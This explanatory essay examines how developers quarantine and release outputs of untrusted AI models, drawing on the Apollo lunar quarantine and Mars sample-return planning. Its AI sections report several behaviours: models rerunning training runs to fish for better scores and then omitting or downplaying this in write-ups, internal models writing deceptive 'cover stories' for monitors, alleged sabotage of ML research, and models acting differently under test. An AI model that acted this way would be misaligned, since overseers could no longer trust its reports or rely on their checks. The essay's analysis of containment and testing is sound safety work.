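# Quarantine and release criteria for the outputs of dangerous AI experiments

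## What it means to hold back the results of an AI experiment

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces a proof, a program, a dataset or a design for a molecule, its developer can release the result at once, or hold it back and test it first. Holding it back makes most sense when the result comes from an *untrusted model*, one whose developers cannot rule out that it makes dangerous errors or works against their wishes. Developers still run such models, often because they have nothing more capable. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Someone has to decide separately which of the models' *outputs* to release, since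 people outside want many of them. An output is anything an AI experiment produces that could leave it: text, proofs, code, data, designs or the trained model itself.

A developer might run an unreleased model overnight on the source code of a program that millions of computers use. The model produces a report that describes a flaw that would let an attacker take over a computer running the program, and includes a patch. The report looks very useful, but the flaw may not exist, or the patch may fix it and introduce another. If the report is entirely correct, anyone who reads it before the patch goes out will have a method of attack.

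Anthropic holds back results on a large scale. It uses its Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read) for security flaws. On a public dashboard, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The software's maintainers, often volunteers, had patched 629.

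### What could be wrong with a useful result

A reported flaw that does not exist is the easiest problem to catch, because a reviewer can follow the steps in the report and see whether the program breaks. Software does much of this work for errors in how a program handles memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a tool that separates real crashes from imagined ones, and reports having found no false positives in the video library FFmpeg. In Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, however, the internet company Cloudflare warned of many false alarms, especially in C and C++, where memory errors are common. The two accounts may be compatible. Cloudflare's complaint was about "speculative or unverified" issues, and if nobody had yet used those to produce a crash, the lack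 of false positives in FFmpeg is due more to the mechanical check than to the model.

Claims about research take longer to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training method. Both models struggled, and both reran near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved state of a model in training), then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. On a generous reading, Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the gain of a recent human invention, but this fell to 15% when the evaluators compared the methods at similar running times. The write-ups contained no directly false statements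 about novelty, but they omitted that the methods did little or already existed, so people could see the problem only by going back to the runs.

A hidden fault is even harder to catch because the output does its job. A patch can close the flaw and pass the usual tests while containing a fault that nobody thought to test for. Even a visible fault can be hard to trace to its cause, as a dispute from November 2026 illustrates. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported a complaint by Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when people use the model, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training its newest one. Nobody has proved the accusation. A user with a piece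 of bad code would struggle to identify the cause, since deliberate sabotage, a skill limited by the developer and an honest mistake can all produce the same code. An inspector needs evidence from outside the output, such as a log of how the model worked or a second version that somebody else wrote.

Confirming that a dangerous finding is true does not make it safer to release, because an attacker would want it more if it held up under review. The reviewer needs to know who could use the finding and whether the people able to fix the problem have had time to do so. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details. For some of the flaws, they instead published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but once the document is released, anyone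 can confirm that it is the one the team had when it published the hash.

### Containment, quarantine and the terms of release

*Containment* is the set of physical or technical barriers that keep material from getting out, such as a sealed laboratory or a computer without an internet connection. *Quarantine* is keeping the material in containment while someone tests it and decides whether to release it. The *release criterion* is the condition the material must meet before it leaves. It is set in advance because a developer who has already seen an attractive result can choose a condition that the result meets. In a *staged release*, the material goes to successively larger groups, with a review between stages.

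The rules for software flaws that Claude discovers have most of these parts. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms a finding before it leaves the company, and the maintainer hears of it first. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, or once a patch exists, whichever comes first. The earlier deadline was 90 days. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for a further 30 days after the patch so that users can install it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a public ledger shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer has been told. It then shows the severity, and adds the project's name only when the deadline has passed. Most of these disclosures depend on time, so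 a flaw can become public while it is still dangerous. The reasoning is that a maintainer without a deadline might never fix it.

The model produces results faster than people can examine them, which has weakened human review as a release criterion. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out, that the company might eventually have to relax this, and that it would announce any change beforehand. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent had gone directly to maintainers without the same independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and the dashboard carries a warning that these may contain false positives.

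### Where the harm happens

Each kind of output causes harm at a particular point, and a check is most useful just before it. Code does nothing until a machine runs it, so inspectors can read it or run it in containment before releasing it. A dataset causes harm through the models people train on it, perhaps months later and at another company. A laboratory has to make a molecule from its design, which gives suppliers a chance to refuse to sell the materials. A trained model can produce code, data and molecular designs wherever someone has a copy. Copying it requires only its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour.

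Inspecting a text exposes the inspector to its effects, because somebody has to read it. The reader may learn something dangerous and be unable to unlearn it. The text may also mislead the reader, who signs the release, into reporting that it is safe. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This anonymous forecast is weak evidence by itself, but Mills's sources also described advanced internal models writing a deceptive "cover story" in place of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

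One way to reduce the exposure is to have a machine judge the outputs it can. When an unreleased Claude model improved a long-standing result about prime numbers in August 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof in a formal language that a program can check step by step, so confidence in the proof does not depend on how persuasive the prose is. Few outputs can be checked this way, and no program can certify, for example, that a policy memo is honest.

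Writers on AI risk long ago proposed isolating a powerful AI and taking only its answers, an arrangement they called an "oracle" in a "box". This isolation blocks every route out except the answers, but it doesn't settle which answers people can safely read or act on.

### Release usually cannot be undone

Someone who publishes a file cannot recall it as a laboratory might recall a vial posted to the wrong address, because every recipient can easily make perfect copies and nobody knows how many exist. For models, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between the periods before and after the weights become publicly available. Before then, the developer runs the model on its own terms and keeps some control over its use. Afterwards, users can copy, modify, retrain and redistribute it without the developer's knowledge.

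Safety rules for open-weight models focus on the period before release. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line until a new evaluation. If a danger is discovered only after release, the model cannot be recalled, and the framework relies on everyone else who uses or hosts it to respond. The only safeguard that remains with the weights is the model's safety training, which further training by a user may remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another problem that no single review will catch. Each release in a series may raise the risk by an acceptable amount while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

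The main argument for releasing in stages is that a release can't be undone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in successively larger versions during 2019, the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. But staging adds safety only until the full weights are released, because after that the developer can't stop the release, whatever a later review finds.

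### The two errors

Whoever decides on release can err by releasing something hazardous or by holding back something that is harmless or would have done more good than harm. A developer can correct the second mistake by releasing the output later, but often can never correct the first. This difference is a reason to hold back outputs in doubtful cases, though it may not justify doing so every time.

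That conclusion overlooks the harm done by waiting, which also grows and is sometimes just as permanent. By November, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed. Some of the rest were duplicates of known bugs, but the company acknowledges that many real ones were waiting for lack of capacity. A quarantined flaw remains in the software, where an attacker may find it independently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the general point by measuring delay separately for each party. If attackers can switch to a comparable model within a week while a hospital's security staff wait six months for access, withholding has helped the attackers.

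An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Developers usually keep using the models they hold back, a practice called *internal deployment*, and Mills attributes a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to unreleased models.

### Testing for a hazard nobody has seen

Space agencies have worked on when to release quarantined material for longer than AI developers have. NASA quarantined the first Moon rocks and the returning astronauts in 1969, and when the US National Academies considered bringing samples back from Mars, the central question was what criteria the samples must meet before leaving quarantine. The planners were looking for an organism that no one had ever seen and that probably did not exist, but that might multiply if it escaped, much as a leaked file can be copied. The comparison is limited because an untrusted model,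 unlike a rock, may behave differently when it is being tested.

How much planners can learn from a test depends on three quantities, which a throat swab can illustrate. In an invented example, 1,000 people with sore throats visit a clinic, and 200 of them have a bacterial infection. The *prior probability*, the chance of infection before any test, is therefore 20%. The swab's *sensitivity*, the share of infections present in the material tested that it detects, is 90%, so it finds 180 and misses 20. Its *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative, is 95%, so 760 of the 800 uninfected people test negative and 40 get false alarms. In total, 780 people test negative, and 20 of them, or 1 in 39, are infected.

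In a school during an outbreak, where 600 of 1,000 sore throats are bacterial, the same swab misses 60 infections and correctly clears 380 people. A negative result is now wrong about 1 time in 7, even though the test hasn't changed. Passing a test therefore means little until someone has estimated how likely the hazard was beforehand. *Mars sample return campaign*, a protocol from a joint team of the American and European space agencies, uses a Bayesian statistical framework, which takes that prior likelihood into account, to judge whether samples may be safe to release.

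These terms also help readers avoid misreading a good number. Anthropic reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%. In medical statistics, that term means sensitivity, but Anthropic measured the share of reviewed alarms that turned out to be real, which at the clinic would be 180 out of 220. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed. It also may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe.

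When nobody has seen a hazard, inspectors can directly measure only the test's specificity, by running it on material they know to be harmless and counting the alarms. They must use judgement to estimate the prior probability. They can't directly measure sensitivity because they have no specimens of the hazard. They can plant faults and count how many the test finds, but that only measures the test against faults that people were able to imagine.

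## The Apollo quarantine, 1969 to 1971

Most scientists in the early 1960s thought the Moon was lifeless, and NASA's first plan for handling Moon rocks included no quarantine. In February 1964, engineers at the agency's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston proposed a clean room about ten feet square to keep Earth's air off the rocks. By late 1967, although nobody had found a lunar organism, NASA had built a laboratory of about 83,000 square feet, designed to keep anything on the rocks from getting out.

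### How an unlikely hazard won a laboratory

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, first worried that spacecraft might carry Earth's microbes to other worlds and ruin the search for life there. That concern led to a second one, *back contamination*, which is harm to Earth from organisms that a space mission carries back. The astronomer Carl Sagan, then little known, took up the warning in 1962. He thought harmful lunar microbes were extremely unlikely to exist, but argued that any that did might "multiply explosively" on Earth. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), a history drawn from NASA's records, the agency paid little attention to the risk until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing in April 1963.

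At a two-day National Academy of Sciences conference in July 1964, biologists and federal officials concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. A lunar organism might cause disease, or it might overgrow Earth's own species without infecting them, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. The participants recommended holding astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind biological barriers. Compton (1989), in *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of lunar exploration, quotes their caution about negative results in the search for life: "they will merely mean that it has not been found."

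The Public Health Service had the legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the country. In 1965, James Goddard, who ran its disease centre in Atlanta, told NASA that immigration officials would not admit the astronauts unless the agency changed its recovery plans. He estimated that a proper quarantine could cost $50 million. The Department of Agriculture also claimed authority over threats to crops, and the Department of the Interior over threats to wildlife.

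Congress mostly argued about the cost and about whether to spend more of NASA's money in Texas, which already had a great deal of it. According to the chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), a House subcommittee rejected the request for $9.1 million in February 1966 and relented five weeks later. No member wanted to publicly oppose protecting Earth. The House passed the bill by 349 votes to 10, and Congress eventually settled on $8.1 million.

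George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told the House in March that the chance of bringing back something deadly was "one in a hundred million." At a later hearing he put it at one in a billion. Carter comments that the odds had "somehow" lengthened by a factor of ten. About 3.4 billion people were alive in 1966, so if the worst case killed everyone, the first estimate implies 34 expected deaths and the second about 3. Assuming the laboratory would have worked, the building cost roughly $240,000 per expected death averted under the first estimate and $2.4 million under the second.

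### Who had the last word

In 1966, NASA and the regulators set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. Pugel (2017), in *Restricted by Whom*, counts eleven seats: six for NASA, two for the Public Health Service, and one each for Agriculture, the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The chairman, David Sencer, came from the Public Health Service. The regulators insisted on removing the word "advisory" from the committee's name, then spent more than eighteen months negotiating its powers.

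Under the agreement of August 1967, the regulatory agencies could not take any action that affected the lunar programme, such as refusing entry to the astronauts, unless the agencies on the committee unanimously recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it had a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless the safe conduct of the mission required it.

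Splashdown tested that exception. Planners had wanted a ship to hoist the closed capsule aboard and connect it to a sealed shelter. In October 1966, they learned that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean. The committee then pressed for a biological filter on the vent that drew air through the floating capsule. Deke Slayton, who directed flight crew operations, replied that a filter would leave the cabin dangerously hot and short of fresh air within about ten minutes.

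Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator in April 1969 that the plan "violates the concept of containment." Compton reports that the committee considered asking for a delay, but decided to require a filter on later flights, and on the first only if it caused no delay. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, thought opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He also saw that Apollo was moving too fast for the committee to stop it. The committee did win some changes. The crew would clean Moon dust from the cabin and put on sealed suits before leaving it, and swimmers would disinfect the hatch. Members approved this plan in a telephone conference two months before launch.

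NASA's rules also put human life ahead of quarantine. NASA planned to break quarantine if the capsule began to sink, if fire broke out in the crew's quarters, or if an astronaut needed care that the laboratory could not give. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal saw that the last rule was flawed because it would have sent an astronaut gravely ill with a lunar infection to a hospital, when he was the person it was most important to keep in quarantine.

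### Testing only for harm

Baylor University's College of Medicine wrote NASA's test plan, the *Comprehensive biological protocol for the lunar sample receiving laboratory* (1967), which was more than 500 pages long and known as the Baylor Protocol. The wider quarantine programme began from a *positive hypothesis*, an assumption that the hazard is present, which testing must refute. Planners were to assume that dangerous, multiplying microorganisms lived on the Moon, though few of those involved believed it.

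Baylor's tests needed a lot of rock. In February 1967, Vishniac asked what would happen if the astronauts had to leave early and came home with only a few grams, or with nothing but the dust they had inhaled. He proposed looking only for infectious organisms that posed a clear danger, and dropping the search for life in general. According to Compton, Vishniac also argued that if planetary exploration continued, any extraterrestrial organisms were bound to reach Earth eventually, however strict the precautions. Managers in Houston privately welcomed the proposal, since some of them thought the quarantine was becoming unworkable, and the committee adopted it.

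Vishniac's first reason is good because a test that uses up the whole sample leaves nothing to release. His second is weaker, because if every organism eventually gets through, a quarantine only gains time, and knowing that something is alive would help people use that time. A test for harm also detects only harm to the species tested, during the weeks it runs. It could easily miss the conference's crabgrass, which doesn't make anything ill. Planners for Mars samples later returned to testing for any life, harmful or not.

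The committee still needed to decide how much rock to use for safety tests. In June 1967 it calculated that an acceptable set of tests would take 1.2 kilograms, while a scientific conference had recommended using no more than 5% of the rock. Meeting both conditions required the astronauts to bring back at least 24 kilograms, and Apollo 11 returned with less. Geologists waiting for samples complained that the protocol "wasted" them, and the argument continued into 1969.

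The *capture rate* is the chance that the portion tested contains the hazard, if the hazard is somewhere in the whole. For a 5% sample, this chance depends on how the hazard is distributed. Microbes spread evenly through the soil would be in almost any 5% of it. If they lived in one small rock, a random 5% would include that rock about 1 time in 20, and even a perfect test would find nothing the other 19 times.

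The release criteria distinguished three results. If nothing grew and no test species was harmed, the rocks could be released after review. If something multiplied without doing harm, the committee and the regulators would decide whether to release the rocks, perhaps with conditions. If something multiplied and did harm, their decision would depend on where the organism came from. If it came from Earth, they could release the rocks. If its origin was unknown, they would first require *sterilisation*, treatment that destroys any hazard in the material. They could also restrict a doubtful sample to laboratories with a biological barrier. Once the committee's representative in Houston certified that the tests were complete, the director of the Manned Spacecraft Center would order the release.

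### From the Pacific to Houston

Containment began with the astronauts. Before leaving the Moon on 21 July 1969, they brushed off their suits, and during the flight home they vacuumed the cabin while its air passed repeatedly through canisters that trapped fine particles. The capsule came down in the Pacific on 24 July. Swimmers passed isolation suits through the hatch and sprayed disinfectant around the vents. The crew climbed into a raft, where they were doused with bleach. A helicopter then took them to the carrier USS *Hornet*, and the swimmers sank the raft.

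On the *Hornet*, the three men walked into a converted travel trailer, kept below outside pressure so that any leak would draw air in. A doctor and an engineer were sealed in with them. The rocks were flown ahead and reached Houston on 25 July. The trailer followed by ship, aircraft and truck, and the crew entered the Lunar Receiving Laboratory early on 27 July.

There, doctors examined the astronauts every day. The crew could leave 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material if they stayed well, or if the doctors could trace any illness to a familiar cause. Because the count began on the Moon, the astronauts would spend only 18 of those days on Earth. Technicians behind a second barrier sterilised the outside of the rock boxes and opened them in a vacuum chamber, working through built-in gloves. They cultured some of the material, with and without oxygen, to see whether anything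 grew. They also exposed plants, mice, fish, shrimp and tissue cultures to it. The schedule allowed 30 days for these tests, or 60 if ordinary microbes had contaminated the samples.

Nothing harmful appeared. The committee released the crew on 11 August, and NASA began sending out rocks on 12 September. NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, prepared by former laboratory staff, gives the usual hold for rocks as 50 to 80 days.

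The work also showed how hard it is to prevent false alarms in such tests. During a rehearsal in March 1969, with no Moon rock in the building, every mouse died. The one surprising organism of the whole programme later turned out to be from Earth. Staff found living bacteria, of a species common in the human throat, in a camera that the Apollo 12 crew had retrieved from an old robotic lander. Carter accepts the explanation that a technician breathed on the camera before launch and the bacteria survived for years on the Moon, but they may instead have come from the people who tested the camera in Houston.

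### What leaked

Inspectors had known for months that the laboratory was unreliable. An examination in October 1968 found 82 problems, according to CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023), and a December review listed about 140. Gloves cracked under the pressure difference between the cabinets and the room. Autoclaves, the steam chambers that sterilised equipment, kept filling with water. In the March rehearsal, no section of the laboratory finished its work without a break in containment.

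An engineer proposed testing the barriers with the microbe that causes Q fever, which usually incapacitates people without killing them. The Houston centre objected, and the committee advised against it because a leak might have sickened much of the workforce just before the launch. Nobody then tested the barriers with a live organism. After another rehearsal in June, technical staff saw little improvement, but the acting director declared the laboratory ready. The people in charge of each area certified that they had made the required repairs, the last of them signing less than 24 hours before splashdown. No outside inspector returned to check the repairs.

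The capsule was designed to vent cabin air into the atmosphere on the way down, and it continued to ventilate in the water. NASA had rejected a filter for the descent because it would have weighed 30 pounds. The isolation suits probably leaked, since they had salt water inside them when the crew took them off.

Historians disagree about how many people the laboratory exposed. The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot, who used archival records for *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023), counted 24 workers exposed and quarantined in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned, according to Scoles in *Cosmic luck*. Carter, who also worked from NASA's records, counts six, as did Time's *Terrestrial Troubles* in August 1969, after a leak sent four technicians to join the astronauts. Neither total includes unreported exposures. The National Research Council found that many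 breaches went unreported because staff who thought the Moon was sterile, and who knew about the open capsule, saw little point in the rules. When a cut glove exposed 11 people to Apollo 12 material in December 1969, others fled before the guards arrived.

In NASA's account, former staff maintain that no leak ever compromised containment. They can mean only that the exposed people they knew about stayed inside the outer barrier, which leaves out the exposure of the ocean and the people who ran away. The record fits better with the verdict of the National Research Council, which judged the quarantine a failure and concluded that lethal lunar microbes would have infected Earth in both the Pacific and Houston.

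### Was the quarantine for show?

Degroot argues that officials privately agreed that lunar microbes, if they existed, would escape, while NASA told the public that it could contain them. He writes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed." In his view, the agency put likely dangers to three astronauts ahead of an unlikely danger to everyone, partly because it feared that a delay would let the Soviet Union land first.

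Some people in the programme seem to have thought the same at the time. Martin Alexander, a microbiologist at Cornell, told Time (*Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*) that he had heard insiders say, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?" This quote is second-hand and comes from a critic. Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's flight control, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory," but he objected to NASA having one at all.

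The best reply is that the scientists at the 1964 conference never expected perfect containment. Scoles reports that they hoped to slow an organism's escape until someone could develop a countermeasure, and a leaky barrier can do that. How much it helps depends on the organism. One that thrived in seawater would have escaped before the trailer door closed, as Vishniac feared, and no improvement in Houston would have mattered. One that spread only from person to person might well have died in the ocean, so the measure that mattered was sealing three men in a trailer, and that mostly worked.

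Degroot also writes that the protocol would have "accelerated" a release. This is hard to believe if the alternative was no quarantine. It is more plausible if the alternative was to postpone the landing until the equipment worked, which the committee considered but decided not to request.

Defenders can also point to the lessons learned from the quarantine, an experience the National Research Council considered valuable despite its criticism. The Council advised planners of a Mars laboratory to keep the design simple, allow more time for training, and stop mission managers from overruling containment for convenience. The failures behind these lessons were harmless only because the Moon was sterile. The lessons therefore justify having tried the quarantine, but not telling the public that the barriers would hold.

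### What 21 days can show

The committee chose 21 days based on diseases on Earth. Most known agents produce symptoms within that time, and those that cause fast-moving epidemics usually spread sooner. This is a sensible way to choose a period when nobody has a specimen, but it can miss slower diseases. Rabies often takes one to three months to appear, and leprosy takes years.

The value of a quarantine in which nobody falls ill depends on *f*, the fraction of harmful agents the crew might plausibly carry that would cause visible illness within 21 days. If the risk was small to begin with, such a quarantine multiplies it by roughly 1 − *f*. The risk falls to a tenth of what it was if *f* is 90%, and by half if *f* is 50%. For an agent that always takes longer than three weeks to cause visible illness, *f* is zero and the risk doesn't change. Nobody could measure *f* for lunar organisms. The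 committee took its value from microbes that had evolved alongside their hosts, which a lunar microbe would not have done.

Three men are also a small sample. If an agent made 30% of exposed people ill within the quarantine period, all three would stay well about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Over three missions, the chance that all nine astronauts would stay well drops to 4%, provided the same agent was present at every landing site. Repeating a 21-day hold is therefore much more likely to reveal an agent that acts quickly but affects only some of the people exposed, but it can't reveal one that takes longer than 21 days to cause illness. Any fixed hold has the same limit, including the 24 hours that Anthropic set for Claude Mythos Preview.

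A longer quarantine would have caught more diseases, but no government was going to confine astronauts for the years that leprosy can take to appear. The planners seem to have understood this, and they stored blood serum from everyone who might be exposed, to serve as a baseline if medical problems appeared years later. Such monitoring can identify a slow disease, but only after its carriers have gone home. Rocks are easier to quarantine because they can be held indefinitely and sterilized with heat that would kill a person.

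By January 1970, after results from two missions, the committee was ready to recommend ending the crew quarantine. The Academy's Space Science Board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13 because that mission was heading for a different kind of terrain, but the crew never landed. Compton reports that NASA kept it for Apollo 14 because the astronauts were due to bring back a deep core, which might differ from the surface soil. On 28 April 1971, after negative results from three missions, NASA announced the end of quarantine for crews and samples. By then the Apollo 11 crew had been out of quarantine for twenty months without any sign of a lunar illness, which was stronger evidence against slow-acting agents than their three weeks in isolation had been. By Pugel's count, about a quarter of the rock Apollo astronauts collected came back under quarantine.

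## The rules and arithmetic for releasing Mars samples

In 2002, scientists at the National Research Council drew up a rule for releasing Martian rock. They expected inspectors to finish testing without knowing whether the rock contained life, so they focused mainly on what to do in that case. NASA's Perseverance rover has since collected samples of about 10 to 25 grams each in and around Jezero Crater, and the tubes are still on Mars. Planners have also narrowed the question inspectors must answer and worked out how to calculate the number of tests needed.

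### Three possible findings

Staff in the quarantine laboratory would first sort the material into categories, such as individual drill cores or soil from different places. They would then test a portion of each category for organic carbon, the carbon in compounds like those that make up living things, starting with the largest category because a test uses up the smallest fraction of it. If the large categories kept testing negative, staff might be justified in taking less from the small ones. This would save scarce material, but it assumes that life was no more likely to occur in the rarer kinds.

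If the samples showed clear evidence of life, which the National Research Council considered the least likely finding, biologists would get the entire collection. Until a suitable laboratory was built and staffed, samples could leave only if the biological work required it, and only after sterilisation.

If the tests found no detectable organic carbon, no sign of metabolism or infection, and no other trace of past or present life, untreated portions could go to ordinary laboratories.

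In the uncertain case, which the Council thought by far the most likely, the tests would find a little organic matter or something that resembled a microbe. Untreated portions would then stay in quarantine until scientists had ruled out Martian life, while sterilised portions would leave promptly. The Council had good reason to expect this result, because traces of life might have come from Earth on the spacecraft or from the laboratory, and researchers who hope to find life are reluctant to declare a rock barren. There was also the precedent of ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. A team reported possible traces of ancient life in it in 1996, and scientists still disagreed more than five years later.

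Causing no harm was enough for the release of the Apollo samples, but it would not have been enough for a Mars sample. If a sample contained organic carbon but infected none of the species in the laboratory, the Council would still have classed it as uncertain. It suggested that staff might move such a sample from biosafety level 4, the strictest level of laboratory containment, to level 3. Level 3's looser standards allow a larger building, where scientists could test the sample on, for example, a model of the ocean's microbial life. If it passed enough tests, they might be able to release the rest of it untreated. The drawback is that staff would have to weaken containment to run the tests that might clear the sample.

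Untreated portions could also go to another approved containment laboratory, in containers that met rules set by containment experts. The Council mainly had in mind an international partner that wanted to build its own laboratory. Such a transfer extends the quarantine to a second building, from which material could also escape.

### Why sterilised portions can leave first

The dispute over whether the samples contain life might never end, and the National Research Council did not want to hold everything back for a period "indefinite but measured in years." A sterilised portion can be released without settling the dispute, because the treatment destroys any organism in it. The Council defined sterilisation as heat or gamma radiation strong enough to kill any known organism on Earth, and advised planners not to wait for an answer on life before using it.

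The equipment that measures organic carbon precisely was too large for a small level 4 laboratory. Staff would therefore have to sterilise portions of the samples and send them out for the first test before anyone could classify the samples.

The Council proposed four uses for the material. Staff would sterilise some whole for geochemists. They would crush some and extract its organic compounds, either by heating it in steps to about 350°C or by washing it with a supercritical fluid, a substance so hot and compressed that it is neither quite a liquid nor quite a gas. The extracts could go to outside laboratories, and staff would sterilise the crushed residue again in case something had survived inside the mineral grains. They would leave some material untreated for tests of infection and growth, which sterilisation would ruin, and store the rest for studies nobody had yet thought of.

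The Council thought that supercritical fluids probably killed everything they touched, but it wanted experiments to confirm this before any extract left containment. Those experiments could only use organisms from Earth. In 2012 the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* pointed out that people had developed sterilisation methods for life based on carbon and water. Laboratories usually check that sterilisation has worked by trying to grow survivors, but most microbes in nature will not grow in a laboratory. If Martian life used another chemistry, scientists might struggle to detect it and to be sure they had killed it.

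This objection seems weaker for carbon-based life, since enough heat breaks down complex carbon molecules from any organism. Heat also acts on everything in the portion, including hazards nobody has thought of. The nearest equivalent for AI training data is filtering, which removes only what the filter can detect.

### From predicting harm to excluding life

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the planetary protection policy that guides space agencies under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. According to the European Science Foundation, the policy makes either a proven sterilisation process or a programme of life detection and hazard testing an "absolute precondition" for distributing any portion of a Mars sample. The policy did not specify how much testing was enough. In 2022 a COSPAR working group (Kminek and colleagues) published a Sample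 Safety Assessment Framework to help planners decide.

The group set out to assess whether Mars samples could harm Earth, but concluded that nobody could predict this. Ecologists can't reliably predict what a known species from Earth will do in a new place, and a Martian organism would be far less familiar. The European Science Foundation had listed the events that would have to happen in sequence for harm to occur: the organism escapes, survives, multiplies, spreads, and then either causes disease or displaces a native species. To model an epidemic, scientists also need an incubation period, a transmission rate and a death rate, and they have none of these for a Martian organism.

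Kminek and colleagues therefore asked only whether inspectors could exclude the presence of Martian life. They included biologically active molecules and things that, like viruses, can't reproduce by themselves. The narrower question is easier to test, but it makes the release criterion stricter, because even a harmless Martian microbe would keep the samples in quarantine. That seems reasonable when nobody can tell a harmless microbe from a harmful one.

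The framework starts from the hypothesis that the samples contain Martian life, whereas scientists normally start by assuming that they don't. A faint, ambiguous chemical trace refutes neither assumption, so a researcher who finds one cannot announce a discovery, and an inspector who finds one cannot release the rock. The two can agree completely about the trace and still start from opposite assumptions, because the researcher is guarding against a false claim of life and the inspector against the release of a living organism.

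When microbiologists isolate an unknown pathogen that kills a large share of its victims, they place it in the highest risk group and move it to a lower one as they learn more. The European Science Foundation recommended putting Mars samples in the same highest group.

If inspectors can't exclude Martian life, routine testing stops and a "Hold and Critical Review" begins. The hold doesn't require anyone to declare that the samples contain life or are dangerous. Under the framework, inspectors can no longer release the samples, which stay in containment while reviewers examine the measures for managing the risk and decide what to do next.

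### How much a negative test is worth

The *level of assurance* is how unlikely a missed hazard must be before anyone declares material safe. Kminek and colleagues proposed to reach it with Bayesian statistics, in which each negative test lowers the probability that the samples contain life. The size of the drop depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity and on the capture rate.

The worked example assumes a prior probability of life of 0.50, a sensitivity of 0.99, a capture rate of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.99. Of 20,000 hypothetical collections of Mars samples, 10,000 would then contain life. The tested portion would include that life in 7,500 of them, and the test would detect it in 7,425. The other 2,575 collections with life would test negative. Of the 10,000 lifeless collections, 100 would give false alarms and 9,900 would test negative. In total, 2,575 of the 12,475 collections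 that test negative would contain life, so the probability of life after one negative test is 0.206.

Inspectors then test a fresh portion from each of those 12,475 collections. Another negative result leaves about 663 collections with life and 9,801 without, and the probability falls to 0.063. In symbols, if *p* is the prior probability, *c* the capture rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the probability of life after *n* negative tests is

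*p*(1 − *cs*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *cs*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)*t*ⁿ].

Most of the remaining doubt in the example comes from sampling. Of the 2,575 collections with life that tested negative the first time, 2,500 had no life in the tested portion, and only 75 had life there that the test missed. A test with perfect sensitivity would have lowered the result only from 0.206 to 0.202.

In the framework's table, inspectors need 77 negative tests in a row at a capture rate of 0.25, but only 15 at 0.75. The formula reproduces both figures if the prior, sensitivity and specificity are all 0.95 and the level of assurance is one in a million. The prior matters much less, since lowering it from 0.95 to 0.50 would only reduce the 15 tests to 12. Because each test consumes rock, inspectors have good reason to work out where in a sample an organism would most likely live before they cut into it.

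The positive hypothesis prevents anyone from releasing the rock just because they think it is unlikely to contain life. Without it, planners could choose a tiny prior, such as a one-in-a-million chance of life in the samples, and declare the samples safe without testing anything. That isn't a wild estimate, since the surface of Mars is dry, cold and exposed to strong radiation.

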